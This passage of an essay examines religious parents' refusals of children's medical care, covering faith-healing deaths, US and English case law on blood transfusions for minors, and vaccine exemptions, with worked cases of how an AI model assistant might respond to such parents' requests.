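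| Response | Benefit to the families | Added deaths or lasting injuries | Net result in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the whole letter | 1,000 | 0.2 | −1,000 |
| Write it without the sentence | 800 | 0 | +800 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The partial letter is the better choice, and this doesn't depend much on the figure of 10,000. The full letter would be better only if a child's death or lasting injury mattered less than 1,000 clear letters, and few people would rate it so low. Someone who thinks no number of clear letters could make up for a child's death would also choose the partial letter, since on these assumptions it adds no deaths.

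The result depends far more on the half a percentage point of extra risk, which is a guess. If surgeons always gave blood in time whatever the letter said, the assistant would add no harm and should write the whole letter. The same would be true if every rival assistant wrote equally forceful letters, because the parents would then run the 1.5% risk with or without this one. But if every assistant followed this reasoning, all of them would write the sentence, and more children would die than if they had all left it out. When a few companies answer most such requests, it is better for each of them to consider what would happen if they all adopted the same policy.

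The calculation can also help an assistant find a better response than the obvious ones. Suppose 1,000 fathers want a letter recommending a suitor, and 20 of them would force their daughters to accept him. A persuasive letter raises the chance that each of these 20 daughters gives in by ten percentage points, so the 20 letters add two forced marriages on average. If a letter is worth one unit to each of the other 980 families and a forced marriage does 1,000 units of harm, writing every letter as requested has a net value of 980 − 2,000 = −1,020 units.

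Now suppose the assistant first asks each father what will happen if his daughter says no. Half of the 20 reveal a threat, so it declines to write for them. This leaves one added forced marriage and a result of −20. Suppose every remaining letter also tells the daughter plainly that she may refuse, and this removes the extra pressure unless the father deletes that sentence. If five of the remaining ten fathers delete it, the added harm falls to half a forced marriage and the result rises to +480. The question and the sentence place almost no burden on the other 980 families.

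Anthropic tells Claude that it isn't the only safeguard against misuse and needn't act as if it were the last. This is true of the hospital letter, since surgeons will read it and a judge may hear the case. It is less reassuring about the father's letter, because his daughter may read it before anyone else has seen it.

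## Refusing blood or medical care for a child

The views described so far agree most about a child who will probably die without an ordinary treatment. Diekema, the English courts and even Galston would all protect that child over the parents' objections. They still disagree about how serious and likely a harm must be, and how hard to avoid by gentler means, to justify overriding the parents. A girl with untreated diabetes and a girl who might bleed during a planned operation could both die because their parents refused treatment, but the risk of death and the available alternatives differ greatly.

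### Deaths after parents relied on prayer

The best-known evidence comes from the paediatrician Seth Asser and the campaigner Rita Swan. For *Child Fatalities from Religion-Motivated Medical Neglect* (1998), they used referrals and searches of records to collect 172 cases of American children who died between 1975 and 1995. They included a case if the parents had withheld medical care because they relied on religious rituals and the documents were good enough to establish the cause of death. They estimated each child's chance of surviving with medical care from the usual survival rate of treated children with the same condition.

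Of the 172 children, 140 died of conditions that more than 90% of children survive with treatment, so at least 126 of them would probably have lived. Another 18 would have had a better than even chance of surviving if treated, and Asser and Swan thought treatment would have helped all but three of the rest at least somewhat.

A collection of deaths can't show how dangerous faith healing is, because nobody knows how many sick children in the same churches recovered without a doctor. It also includes only deaths that somebody noticed, so the total is almost certainly too low. The share of preventable deaths may be too high, because a child's death from an easily treated illness is more likely to attract a prosecutor or reporter than a death from untreatable cancer. Swan had lost a son to meningitis under Christian Science care and founded a group to oppose religious exemptions. Her background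 is a reason to examine closely how she and Asser found their cases, but it doesn't change the children's causes of death.

The newer counts are local. CHILD USA (2025), which opposes the exemptions, cites a website that lists 182 child deaths and stillbirths in Idaho after the state enacted its exemptions. The stillbirths belong in a separate count because they raise questions about care in pregnancy. Christian Today's *34 U.S. states allow religious exemptions from child abuse, neglect laws* reports that an Idaho task force found five children had died unnecessarily in 2013 after their parents refused treatment for religious reasons.

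None of this measures the danger of refusing blood, because Jehovah's Witnesses go to doctors and object to one treatment. Their September 2026 announcement, *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*, states that they do not practise faith healing.

### What American law lets parents refuse

American courts rejected religious defences for withholding medical care from children long before anyone compiled records of the resulting deaths. *Resolving Physician–Parent Disputes Involving Pediatric Patients* (Drabiak, 2021) starts with *People v. Pierson* (1903), in which a New York court held that belief in divine healing did not excuse a parent from getting medical help for a child dying of pneumonia. Justice Rutledge wrote in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944) that religious freedom does not include liberty to expose a child "to ill health or death". Bioethics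 Today notes that Jehovah's Witnesses had no doctrine against transfusion at that time.

*Jehovah's Witnesses v. King County Hospital* (1967) applied *Prince* to blood transfusions. Witnesses in Washington State challenged juvenile judges' practice of taking charge of children so that hospitals could transfuse them. A federal court ruled against the Witnesses, and in 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed in a brief order that cited *Prince* and gave no reasoning. This makes *Prince* better authority on transfusions than its facts suggest, but the Court never explained how ill a child has to be before a judge can order one.

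Lower courts have decided for themselves when to override a parent's refusal of treatment. Drabiak, citing Diekema, finds that judges generally intervene when a child's condition threatens death or substantial bodily harm, the treatment has a high chance of success, going without it carries serious risks, and its benefits outweigh its risks. States differ on how serious the condition must be, and some allow intervention for a "substantial medical problem" that is neither an emergency nor imminent.

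*In re Green* (1972) shows how much the severity of the harm can matter. A teenage boy in Pennsylvania had polio and a curved spine, and his mother agreed to a spinal fusion but not to blood transfusions. The state's supreme court held that her religious belief prevailed over the state's interest as long as his life was not in immediate danger, and sent the case back for a judge to find out what the boy wanted. A court that applied the best interests standard could easily have ordered the operation, because a badly curved spine is a serious harm even if it isn't fatal.

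Drabiak complains that newspapers and even judges describe parents as refusing medical care when those parents have accepted most of it. Green's mother wanted the surgery. An assistant can make the same mistake if it reacts to the word "refuse" before asking what the parent has agreed to.

Madeline Kara Neumann died of untreated diabetes in Wisconsin at eleven. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW affirms convictions of praying parents* (2013), her symptoms worsened over a few weeks and then sharply in the last two days. Her Pentecostal parents thought she had flu and prayed for her instead of seeking medical care. Separate juries convicted each parent of second-degree reckless homicide.

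The Neumanns appealed, arguing that Wisconsin law had not given them fair warning. The state's child abuse statute says nobody is guilty of "an offense under this section" solely for treating a child through prayer alone (quoted in Courthouse News). Abrahamson (2013), writing for a six-to-one majority in *State v. Dale R. Neumann*, upheld both convictions. The court considered the abuse and homicide statutes distinct enough for parents to know which conduct is protected (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2013). The majority found that the parents knew they were risking their daughter's life when they failed to call for help while she was in "a coma-like condition" (quoted in Christianity Today, 2013).

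That seems right about the last two days but less satisfying about the weeks before. The abuse statute protected the same prayers then, and parents with no medical training had to recognise for themselves when prayer was no longer enough. An assistant could help at that stage. Suppose a father asks for a healing prayer for his daughter, who has been exhausted and thirsty for weeks and is losing weight. Every view would let the assistant write the prayer. But her symptoms are common signs of childhood diabetes, which is fatal without insulin, so the assistant should tell him this in the same answer and say that she needs to see a doctor today.

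Wisconsin is far from unusual. Pew Research Center's *Most states allow religious exemptions from child abuse and neglect laws*, an older count, found exemptions in the civil child abuse laws of 34 states. Very few states had explicit criminal exemptions before 1974, as the law professor Robert Tuttle told Pew Research Center. They spread when the federal government made exemptions a condition of child-protection funding. Secular Coalition for America's *Medical Neglect* says that it dropped the requirement in 1983 but that states have been slow to repeal their laws. The civil figure may have changed since Pew's count. For the gravest crimes, CHILD USA's list from late 2025 is more recent:

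- a religious defence to manslaughter in Idaho, Iowa, Ohio, Virginia, Louisiana and Mississippi;
- a religious defence to the murder of a child in Washington and West Virginia;
- a religious defence to capital murder in Arkansas.

The American Academy of Pediatrics wants states to repeal the exemptions. In *Conflicts Between Religious or Spiritual Beliefs and Pediatric Care* (2013), it argued that the exemptions leave some children less protected than others and confuse parents about their duty to get treatment. The Academy supports protecting a child when treatment is likely to prevent death or serious disability or to relieve severe pain, a standard close to Diekema's.

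*Medical neglect* (Ward and Baird, 2022), written for the Canadian Paediatric Society, similarly tells doctors to notify child welfare immediately if a child needs urgent care to prevent significant harm and a parent will not or cannot consent. It contrasts two children at risk. One has a life-threatening haemorrhage, and the parents refuse blood. The other has diabetes, and their blood sugar stays too high because the family doesn't keep to the treatment plan. There is time to work with the second family.

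A religious exemption mainly determines whether the state may punish parents, and judges can often still order treatment. It doesn't change how sick a child is. If the assistant used these laws to decide when to warn parents, it might warn the thirsty girl's father in one state and not in another, although insulin works equally well in both.

### Teenagers who refuse blood for themselves

A mature minor is someone under the age of majority who can understand and make a particular medical decision. A mature minor's refusal is the hardest case because she is deciding for herself and may hold the belief as firmly as any adult.

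In *Gillick* (1985), a dispute about contraception, the House of Lords held that a child under sixteen can consent to treatment if she understands it well enough. But English courts can overrule a competent minor's refusal of treatment until she turns eighteen, and University Hospital Southampton's *Overruling the capacitous refusal of blood* calls this a paradox. The asymmetry has a reasonable defence. If a child wrongly consents to a treatment her doctors recommend, the damage is usually limited, but if she wrongly refuses one that would save her life, she can't reconsider.

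39 Essex Chambers' *E & F (Minors: Blood Transfusion)* (2021) summarises the leading case, in which two teenage Jehovah's Witnesses refused blood transfusions. *Jehovah's Witnesses and blood transfusions for 16- and 17-year-olds* (Granet, 2021) gives their ages as 16 years 8 months and 17 years 5 months. E needed her appendix removed and had only a "very theoretical" risk of bleeding to death. F had torn his spleen in a motorbike accident and could have bled catastrophically if a clot came loose. Although both were competent, High Court judges authorised transfusions for them in an emergency. Neither ended up needing one.

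On appeal, they argued for a strong presumption in favour of a competent teenager's decision, which only probable serious harm or death could rebut. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument. Judges must weigh the preservation of life against personal autonomy and decide what is best for the individual, even if that means overriding the individual's "sincere and considered views". The court also distinguished the probability of an event from the gravity of its consequences, since people often confuse these two senses of risk. In E's case the probability was tiny, but the consequence could have been death.

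Cobb (2024), in *University Hospitals Plymouth NHS Trust v J and others*, reached the opposite result. J was 17 years and 7 months old and needed keyhole surgery on a blocked kidney. His surgeon had done over 190 similar operations and couldn't recall transfusing anyone. J would accept the return of his own lost blood and a drug that helps clotting, but no donated red cells, white cells, platelets or plasma. He told Cobb, the judge, that he would feel "violated" if he woke to find he had received them. Cobb was satisfied that these views were J's own. He expected a forced transfusion to leave J with a much poorer life, and ruled that upholding J's refusal was in his best interests. The operation succeeded and J recovered.

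F was only two months younger than J, so age hardly explains the different results. F's injury was more dangerous, but J's risk was not measurably smaller than E's. With no transfusions in 190 operations, the true rate could still be about 1.6%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials. Cobb called the decision "extremely finely balanced", and another judge could have decided it differently on the same facts.

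Cobb quoted a 1990 case in which a judge ordered blood for a fifteen-year-old Witness and said that courts should be "very slow to allow an infant to martyr himself". The boy refused further transfusions once he turned eighteen, and died. The order gave him more than two years in which he might have changed his mind, and Feinberg's right to an open future is mainly a right to that kind of time. Someone who favours mature minors' autonomy could still say the order only postponed his choice.

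University Hospital Southampton's *Jehovah's Witnesses: a change of direction for surgical children* suggests that J's case could in theory help competent children of any age to refuse blood. Law & Religion UK's *Jehovah's Witnesses and blood transfusion* describes a Scottish case in which a fourteen-year-old girl had a very low risk of needing a transfusion but would not accept one even in an emergency. A report found that she had capacity and fully understood the implications. The judge, Lady Tait, nevertheless authorised a transfusion, giving "appropriate weight to her views", according to Cult Education Institute's *Teenage Jehovah's Witness can receive blood transfusion, judge rules*.

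In *A.C. v. Manitoba* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada tried to state how the weight given to a child's wishes should vary. A fourteen-year-old Jehovah's Witness was bleeding internally from Crohn's disease, and a judge had ordered a transfusion against her will. The Court upheld the Manitoba law behind the order. But Justice Rosalie Abella wrote that a child's views must count for more as she shows more maturity, and that judges should examine her maturity more strictly as the consequences grow more serious. In some cases the child's wishes would then settle the matter. Justice Ian Binnie dissented because he thought a girl who could prove she was capable should be allowed to decide. His position is clearer, but it relies heavily on the test of maturity, and a child could die because of one mistaken assessment.

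Courts and doctors also disagree about whether religious belief can itself undermine competence. The Irish gynaecologist said her patient's judgement was "clouded by her religious beliefs", according to The Irish Times. If she was right, hardly any Witness teenager could be competent to refuse blood. Cobb's approach is more honest because he accepted that J understood what he was doing and then asked separately whether to let him do it.

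If a 17-year-old Witness asks an assistant to help her write down her own refusal, it should generally help. Judges want to know what such patients think, and a clear statement helps them test whether the view is really hers. The assistant should tell her that in England an advance refusal does not bind doctors before she turns eighteen, as happened in J's case, and suggest that she talk to a doctor without her parents. Her letter calls for more care than the contribution view may at first suggest, because it could delay treatment if nobody went to court in time. The Court of Appeal doubted that English doctors can use emergency powers to give blood to a competent patient who foresaw the need for it and refused. The assistant should mention the refusal's possible consequences, and urge her to get emergency care if she is already bleeding. If her father asks for a refusal in her name, the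 assistant could give him questions for her to answer herself.

### Four requests from the Witness mother

The Witness mother's daughter is six, so nobody would treat her as a mature minor. Suppose her operation is three weeks away, the surgeons think she has a 4% chance of needing blood, and half of the children who need blood and don't get it die. Forbidding blood then carries a 2% risk of death, which is 200 times the risk in the vitamin K case. Bloodless techniques might halve the risk to 1%, still 100 times that in the vitamin K case.

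These figures are invented, but if the real ones were similar, the refusal would meet most of Diekema's conditions. The child could die, blood is an effective treatment, and its risks are small by comparison. Most parents would accept a court order, and a judge could make the same order for a secular family. Under the conditions about imminence and less intrusive options, there are still three weeks for discussion. Under the four views, an assistant would treat her requests roughly as follows.

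| Request | Harm threshold | Child's interests first | Wider toleration | Assistant's own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the teaching on blood | Help | Help, and recommend accepting blood if needed | Help | Help |
| List ways to avoid a transfusion | Help, with their limits | Help, if surgery isn't delayed | Help | Help, with their limits |
| Write a letter forbidding blood even if she is dying | Leave out that sentence | Leave it out and advise against it | Galston would leave it out; Kukathas would not require anyone to write it | Leave out that sentence |
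| Plan to move her before a court hearing | Decline | Decline | Galston would decline; Kukathas would not require anyone to help | Decline |

Explaining the doctrine is harmless only if the explanation is current. The September change was the second of 2026. AABB's *Jehovah's Witnesses to Permit Autologous Blood Transfusion* (2026) reports that on 20 March the Governing Body let members decide whether to store their own blood for later use. An assistant that learned the teaching from older texts might tell the mother that her faith forbids red cells. This is no longer true, and the error could lead to her daughter's death.

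People can also rely on outdated rules. AJWRB's *Jehovah's Witness Blood Policy 2026* (2026), from a group critical of the old policy, found that some official pages for clinicians still gave the former rules two days after the September announcement. It also warns that patients may carry advance directives written under those rules. The assistant should look up the current position, give its date, and suggest that the mother check any document she signed earlier.

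The assistant shouldn't tell the mother that her religion now wants her to accept blood. Paul Gillies, a spokesman for the Witnesses, said in Boston 25 News' *Jehovah's Witnesses allow blood-derived products but keep ban on whole-blood transfusions* that members have to pray and study before they decide. The announcement concerns each Witness's own conscience and doesn't mention who decides for a child. *Jehovah's Witnesses and Their Compliance with Regulations on Smoking and Blood Treatment* reports that the community does not reject or stigmatise children whom doctors transfuse against their parents' wishes. That may comfort the mother if she fears that other believers will shun her daughter, but it won't address a private fear for her daughter's soul.

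A list of ways to avoid transfusion helps the girl whether or not the doctrine is right, because she is better off not needing blood. The mother could ask the surgeons about keyhole surgery, treating any anaemia beforehand, cell salvage and tranexamic acid, the clotting drug J agreed to. The assistant should also explain the limits of these options. J's surgeons said cell salvage works only if bleeding is fairly slow, and they were still considering whether the clotting drug might cause dangerous clots. Storing the girl's own blood would take time, and little could be taken because a six-year-old has only about a litre and a half.

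Postponing an operation to avoid a blood transfusion may make a transfusion more likely. In J's case, further delay risked infection and the loss of the kidney, and removing a kidney carries a higher risk of bleeding than the surgery he needed. The assistant should tell the mother to ask about the effects of a delay before she requests one.

The letter needs the most judgement. *Orthopaedic Trauma Management in the Jehovah's Witness Population*, an American review, says that doctors do not need parental consent to treat a child whose life is in danger and should not delay a transfusion to clarify beliefs. So if the letter forbids blood even at the point of death, the hospital should refuse that request. In England the hospital would probably take the letter to a judge before the operation. Christian Today's *Judge rules blood transfusion can be given to son of Jehovah's Witnesses* describes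 an earlier ruling in which Mr Justice Keehan authorised blood for a baby who had "no long-term prospect of survival" without surgery.

The assistant can make the rest of the letter more useful than what the mother asked for. Ward and Baird advise doctors who write to families in a dispute to set out the likelihood, size and timing of each option's benefits and harms. Her letter could ask the surgeons for this information, their plan for bloodless surgery, and the point at which they would transfuse. It could also say that she objects to donated blood and understands that they may ask a court to decide. This would fully express her objection without telling anyone to let her daughter die. If the operation almost never caused serious bleeding, Diekema's first condition might not be met, and the assistant could write the refusal as she worded it while mentioning the remaining risk. Someone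 who put the child's interests first would probably still leave the refusal out, because it could not help the girl.

Suppose the hospital then applies to a court, and the mother asks how to discharge her daughter tonight and drive her to relatives in another state. The assistant should decline to plan the trip, even though it may be lawful because no court order exists yet. It would likewise decline to help Colin Newmark's parents keep him from his doctors.

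The assistant can also tell the mother what might follow if she refuses treatment. Drabiak describes the case of Noah McAdams, a three-year-old in Florida with leukaemia, whose parents missed a chemotherapy appointment in 2019 and said they wanted a second opinion. The hospital called child protection, the sheriff's office issued an alert, and police searched nationwide. Officials took Noah from his parents and placed him with his grandparents for several months, and a judge ordered the chemotherapy. Drabiak thinks doctors often turn to the state too quickly when parents want another opinion, and a mother could fairly make the same complaint about a hospital that refused to discuss bloodless surgery.

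The assistant should therefore ask why she wants to leave. If she wants a team with more experience of operating without blood, it can help her request a transfer that her daughter's surgeons know about and consider safe. If she wants to be heard, it can help her find a lawyer and prepare her statement for the judge.

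## Vaccine refusal and risks spread over many people

Refusing a child's blood transfusion endangers one identifiable child. A parent who refuses the measles vaccine also endangers her own child, though usually much less, and slightly raises the risk to everyone that child meets. People disagree about whether such a small increase counts as harming others, and the answer depends partly on the size of the increase and how many people it affects.

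### How many people have to be immune

Epidemiologists write R0 for the average number of people one patient would infect if nobody were immune. For measles the usual estimates run from 12 to 18. If a share p of the population is immune and people mix at random, each patient infects only R0 × (1 − p) others. When that number is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. This happens when

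p > 1 − 1/R0

The right-hand side, 1 − 1/R0, is the herd immunity threshold. It is 91.7% with an R0 of 12 and 94.4% with an R0 of 18.

Those are shares of people who are immune, and a few vaccinated people are not immune. *Tracking measles cases in the United States* (McPhillips, Stiles and colleagues, 2026) reports that two doses are about 97% effective. Dividing by 0.97 gives the share who need both doses, which is 94.5% for the lower R0 and 97.4% for the higher. The American target of 95% is therefore just enough if R0 is 12 and too low if it is 18. *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) reports that coverage among kindergartners fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26, and that all but 11 states are now below 95%.

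Averages hide the places where measles spreads. The table compares three invented communities, with an R0 of 12, after somebody brings measles in.

| Community | Share vaccinated | People the first patient infects | Unvaccinated child's chance of measles | Cases one more refusal adds among other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town of 20,000 | 98% | 0.6 | 0.15% | 0.002 |
| School of 100 | 90% | 1.5 | 60% | 0.8 |
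| School of 100 | 70% | 3.9 | 98% | 0.09 |

The school figures are rough because they assume that an outbreak has taken hold and that pupils mix only with each other. In the town, one more refusal adds a case among other people about once in every 500 times that measles arrives, while in the school with 90% coverage it adds nearly one case per outbreak.

In the last row, an outbreak infects about 31 children, compared with about 8 in the better-covered school. Yet one more refusal there changes little for the other children, because nearly every unprotected child will catch measles anyway. Refusals therefore do the most combined damage at the school where each family can truthfully say that its own refusal made little difference to anyone else.

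### Exemptions and outbreaks

Daniel Feikin and colleagues (2000), in *Individual and Community Risks of Measles and Pertussis Associated With Personal Exemptions to Immunization*, followed Colorado children aged 3 to 18 over about a decade. Exempt children were 22 times as likely as vaccinated ones to catch measles and about six times as likely to catch whooping cough. At least 11% of the vaccinated children who caught measles in outbreaks caught it from an exempt child. This last figure is the most direct evidence of harm to others, because those children's parents had vaccinated them as the state asked.

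Saad Omer and colleagues (2006), in *Nonmedical Exemptions to School Immunization Requirements*, found about 50% more whooping cough in states that granted exemptions easily. States differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an outbreak traced to its source. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, mentioned one such outbreak in *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), its ruling on New York's vaccine law. New York City's health department linked 44 measles cases to a single child with a religious exemption, 26 of them in students with exemptions and 18 in other people.

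Measles in the United States has since become much worse. USAFacts' *How many measles cases are there in the US?* (2026) gives 2,289 confirmed cases and three deaths for 2025. In Gaines County, Texas, where more than 400 people had caught measles by July 2025, nearly one kindergartner in four lacked the required vaccine, according to CNN's *Measles cases surge to record high since disease was declared eliminated* (2025). By 24 November 2026, that year's count had reached 6,039 cases, and 671 people had been hospitalized, according to The Straits Times' *US CDC reports nine measles-related deaths in 2026* (2026). The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted nine deaths and the states at least 14, because the CDC had stopped using the states' figures. A week before that date, the United States had lost the measles elimination status it had held since 2000.

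Most patients had not been vaccinated. CIDRAP's *US measles outbreak approaches 1,500 cases* (2026) found that in the spring only 4% had received both doses. Most of these patients were children, so the harm fell mainly on people who had not refused the vaccine themselves. Babies normally get their first dose at 12 to 15 months and depend on other people's immunity until then. Hindustan Times' *US and Mexico lose long-standing measles elimination status as disease spreads* (2026) reports that in Pennsylvania dozens of pregnant women tested positive and one woman who had recently given birth died.

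### Whether a negligible contribution is a wrong

A parent in the well-covered town can object that her refusal changes nothing. If harming someone means making that person worse off, she will almost certainly harm nobody outside her family. Mill's test also covers a definite risk of damage to the public, but a chance of one in 500 even if measles arrives hardly looks definite.

In *A libertarian case for mandatory vaccination* (2018), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people must not take part in collectively imposing unjustified risk, however small their own contribution, and that the state may enforce this duty. He compares refusing a vaccine to joining a firing squad that will kill an innocent child whether or not the newcomer joins. The extra bullet makes no difference, but joining is still wrong. The argument fits the school with 70% coverage well, since the outbreak there would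 happen without any one family's refusal.

The firing squad comparison fits the town badly, because too few people there refuse vaccines to create a serious collective risk. It also assumes that refusing a vaccine is a way of acting on other people. A parent may say that she is only leaving her child's body as it is, and that a healthy child is not a weapon. Brennan can reply that she also sends the child to school, which is certainly an act. That reply is convincing, but it makes school attendance the problem, so it applies less to a family that teaches its child at home.

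In *The Ethics of Vaccination* (2019), Alberto Giubilini uses the duty of easy rescue, which requires people to prevent serious harm to others when they can do so with little sacrifice. One vaccination rarely rescues anybody, so he applies the duty to the community, which can protect babies and people with weak immune systems with little sacrifice from each member. Fairness then requires each member to do their share. The argument applies to the parent in the town, who benefits from everyone else's vaccinations without contributing one.

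The fairness argument depends on vaccination being a small burden. For most parents, it means a child with a sore arm and perhaps a fever. An Amish father who believes that vaccinating his son is a sin would say the burden is enormous, and outsiders can't simply overrule him about how heavy it is. They can say that his son bears the medical risk and other people's babies bear some of it too, so his distress shouldn't settle the question. The argument is also weaker when few people object. A town with 98% coverage can excuse a handful of sincere objectors with little danger to anyone, provided their children don't all attend the same school.

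Where families who refuse vaccines are clustered, their refusals jointly cause outbreaks and so count as harm to others. In a town with high vaccination coverage, refusal is closer to unfairness. If an assistant writes exemption letters for several families at one school, its contribution is harder to dismiss as negligible than any single family's.

### Why Diekema would usually leave these parents alone

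In *Responding to Parental Refusals of Immunization of Children* (2005), a report for the American Academy of Pediatrics, Diekema thought an unvaccinated child was worse off even in a highly vaccinated community, but that the remaining risk was usually too low to meet his threshold. An epidemic could raise the risk enough to meet it, and so could a deep, dirty wound in a child with no tetanus protection.

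The recent outbreaks do not seem to change that judgement. AHA's *CDC reports increase in kindergarten vaccine exemptions* puts the number of kindergartners without proof of both measles doses at about 280,000 in 2025–26. If each of the 13 school years had as many, there would be about 3.6 million such pupils. Even if all 6,039 cases had been among them, a pupil's chance of catching measles would have been about 1 in 600. Up to 3 in 1,000 infected children die, so the chance of dying would have been about 1 in 200,000. That is one-twentieth of the risk in the vitamin K case, where Wilkinson did not go to court. Some of those pupils are vaccinated and lack only the paperwork, but correcting for this wouldn't change the answer much.

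During an outbreak in either of the two invented schools, an unvaccinated child would have roughly a 2 or 3 in 1,000 chance of dying, about 20 to 30 times the vitamin K risk. Diekema's exception for epidemics was therefore sensible. His report is about overruling individual parents. A state can consistently decline to do that and still require vaccination for school, because a school rule addresses the combined risk.

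### What the law requires

In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court held that a state could require vaccination of adults who were fit to receive it. Henning Jacobson, a pastor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had refused a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak, and a court fined him $5. He based his case on personal liberty rather than religion. In *Zucht v. King* (1922), the Court let a city require a vaccination certificate before a child could attend school.

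The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021). Czech law required childhood vaccination against nine diseases. The authorities had fined one father about €110 and kept other families' children out of nursery school. The judges voted 16 to one that this did not violate the right to private life. They relied on "social solidarity", the idea that people for whom vaccination carries little risk should accept it to protect those who can't have it. The penalties were moderate, nobody vaccinated a child by force, and children could still attend compulsory school. The ruling therefore gives limited support to harsher laws, and it doesn't require any country to make vaccination compulsory.

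Each American state decides whether to excuse religious objectors from school vaccine requirements. KFF's *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* (2026) counts 45 states, plus Washington, D.C., that allow religious or personal-belief exemptions. California, Connecticut, Maine, New York and West Virginia do not. New York repealed its religious exemption in 2019 after a measles outbreak and later fined three Amish schools $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated pupils. Amish parents and the schools sued, lost, and appealed to the Supreme Court. In December 2025, the justices told the Second Circuit to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, a case about parents who objected to storybooks used in school (Religion Clause, *Supreme Court Remands Amish Parents' Challenge to Ending of Religious Exemptions*, 2025).

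The Second Circuit ruled against the Amish again in June 2026. They had argued that a tiny, isolated group posed far less risk than all the state's medically exempt children combined. The judges refused to assess risk family by family. They said the law addressed aggregated behaviour, and that schools where almost nobody is vaccinated were the clusters New York had been worried about. They also distinguished *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, saying that the vaccine law "does not regulate what children are taught" and that its burden, though it might be heavier, was of a different kind.

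That distinction makes legal sense but would puzzle the parents, who see an injection their faith forbids as at least as serious as a lesson it forbids. The Amish have a stronger argument about medical exemptions, because a child with a medical exemption can spread measles as easily as one with a religious exemption. The court answered that medical exemptions protect the health of children a vaccine would injure, and that they are narrower and much rarer. Before the repeal, religious exemptions outnumbered them five to one.

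WKBW's *Chautauqua Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case* reports that the Amish have petitioned the Supreme Court a second time. On 3 December 2026 the justices turned down an emergency request from a father in Maine, though NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) notes that Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch would have granted it. The refusal doesn't settle the constitutional question, so the law could still change.

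States have mostly been making exemptions easier to get. KFF counts at least nine that have done so since 2025. Texas parents, for example, can now download the form instead of writing to the health department. But legislatures have rejected most of the bolder proposals. IZ Summit Partners (2026) found that only four of 82 bills to weaken school vaccine requirements passed in 2025.

West Virginia's governor ordered religious exemptions from vaccine requirements in January 2025, and a judge ruled for them that November, but the ruling is on hold while the state's highest court considers an appeal. Immunize.org's *Exemptions Permitted for State Childcare and School (K–12) Immunization Requirements* (2026) reports that the health department still processes exemption requests while the board of education tells counties not to accept the exemptions. A parent there could therefore receive an exemption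 that her child's school refuses to honour. An assistant that relied on an old list of states allowing religious exemptions could easily mislead her.

### Whether chatbots change parents' minds

An assistant could add facts about measles to an exemption letter, but parents might ignore them. The best trials of chatbots' influence on parents concern the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. Sehgal and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging*, recruited 930 hesitant parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. A three-minute conversation with a chatbot raised parents' stated intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points out of 100, compared with no message. Official leaflets raised it at least as much, and their effect remained 15 days later, when the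 chatbots' effect had faded.

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake among middle school girls* (Hou et al., 2025) reports a trial in which Chinese parents had access to a vaccine chatbot for two weeks. In that time, 7.1% of them had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents who received only the usual care. The relative difference is large, but more than nine in ten parents with the chatbot did neither. The comparison group had no leaflet, so the trial can't show that conversation works better than reading.

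Neither trial provides much evidence about parents who think a vaccine is sinful, since a religious objection is a different problem from hesitation about safety. The parents in the trials had also agreed to discuss vaccines, while someone who wants a letter has asked for something else. It seems reasonable for an assistant to give the main facts once, link to official material, and not expect to change anyone's mind.

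### Three versions of the exemption letter

Suppose a mother lives in a state with a religious exemption and objects to benefiting from abortion. The father in the Maine case objected on similar grounds, claiming without evidence, according to NPR, that vaccines use cell lines derived from aborted children. His wording was loose, but manufacturers do grow the rubella part of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, and the chickenpox vaccine, in cells descended from foetuses aborted in the 1960s. They don't need new foetal tissue. The assistant should tell her both facts, because either an exaggerated objection or a false denial would mislead her.

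It should then check what her state requires. In Washington a religious exemption takes only a form, while in Oregon parents must first receive counselling about the vaccine. If a letter is useful, it might read:

> I am asking for a religious exemption from the MMR and chickenpox vaccines for my son. I believe it is wrong to benefit from an abortion, and these vaccines are grown in cells that came from one. He has had the vaccines on your list that don't use such cells. If there is measles at school, I will keep him at home for as long as the health department asks.

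The letter states her belief without exaggerating it or asking the school to agree. Her offer to keep him at home protects other children, though it makes things harder for her. Alongside the letter, the assistant should tell her that an unvaccinated child can catch measles easily, that babies and children with weak immune systems may catch it from him, and that she can judge how likely an outbreak is from the school's vaccination rate. If most of his classmates are also unvaccinated, the assistant should say plainly that he is in much greater danger there, and advise vaccination. The school, the state and parents who vaccinate their children provide enough protection that the assistant needn't refuse to help.

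The assistant also shouldn't test her theology. Homeland Security Newswire's *As SCOTUS Rejects Emergency Appeal for Religious Exemption to Vaccines* mentions a New York mother who opposed vaccines because of her Catholic faith, although the Catholic Church supports vaccine mandates. A believer can sincerely disagree with her church. The assistant may tell her what the church teaches, and should make sure the letter presents the belief as her own.

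A second parent says she has no religion but lives in a state that accepts only religious reasons for refusing vaccines, and she asks the assistant to invent a belief for her exemption letter. The assistant should decline because the letter would deceive the school, not because of harm to classmates, since her child is no more dangerous to them than the believer's. She could also be lying under oath if the state requires a sworn statement. False claims hurt sincere believers too, because they give officials a reason to question everyone's faith or abolish the exemption.

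The assistant can still check whether her state allows exemptions for personal beliefs, as KFF lists 16 that do. It should do this first. It can also answer her worries about the vaccine, or help her ask a doctor about a medical exemption if her child has had a serious reaction. Other parents do have a real conviction but can't put it into words. The assistant can ask such a parent what she believes and why, then write down her answers. It should not add doctrines she had never heard of, because it would then be inventing the belief for her.

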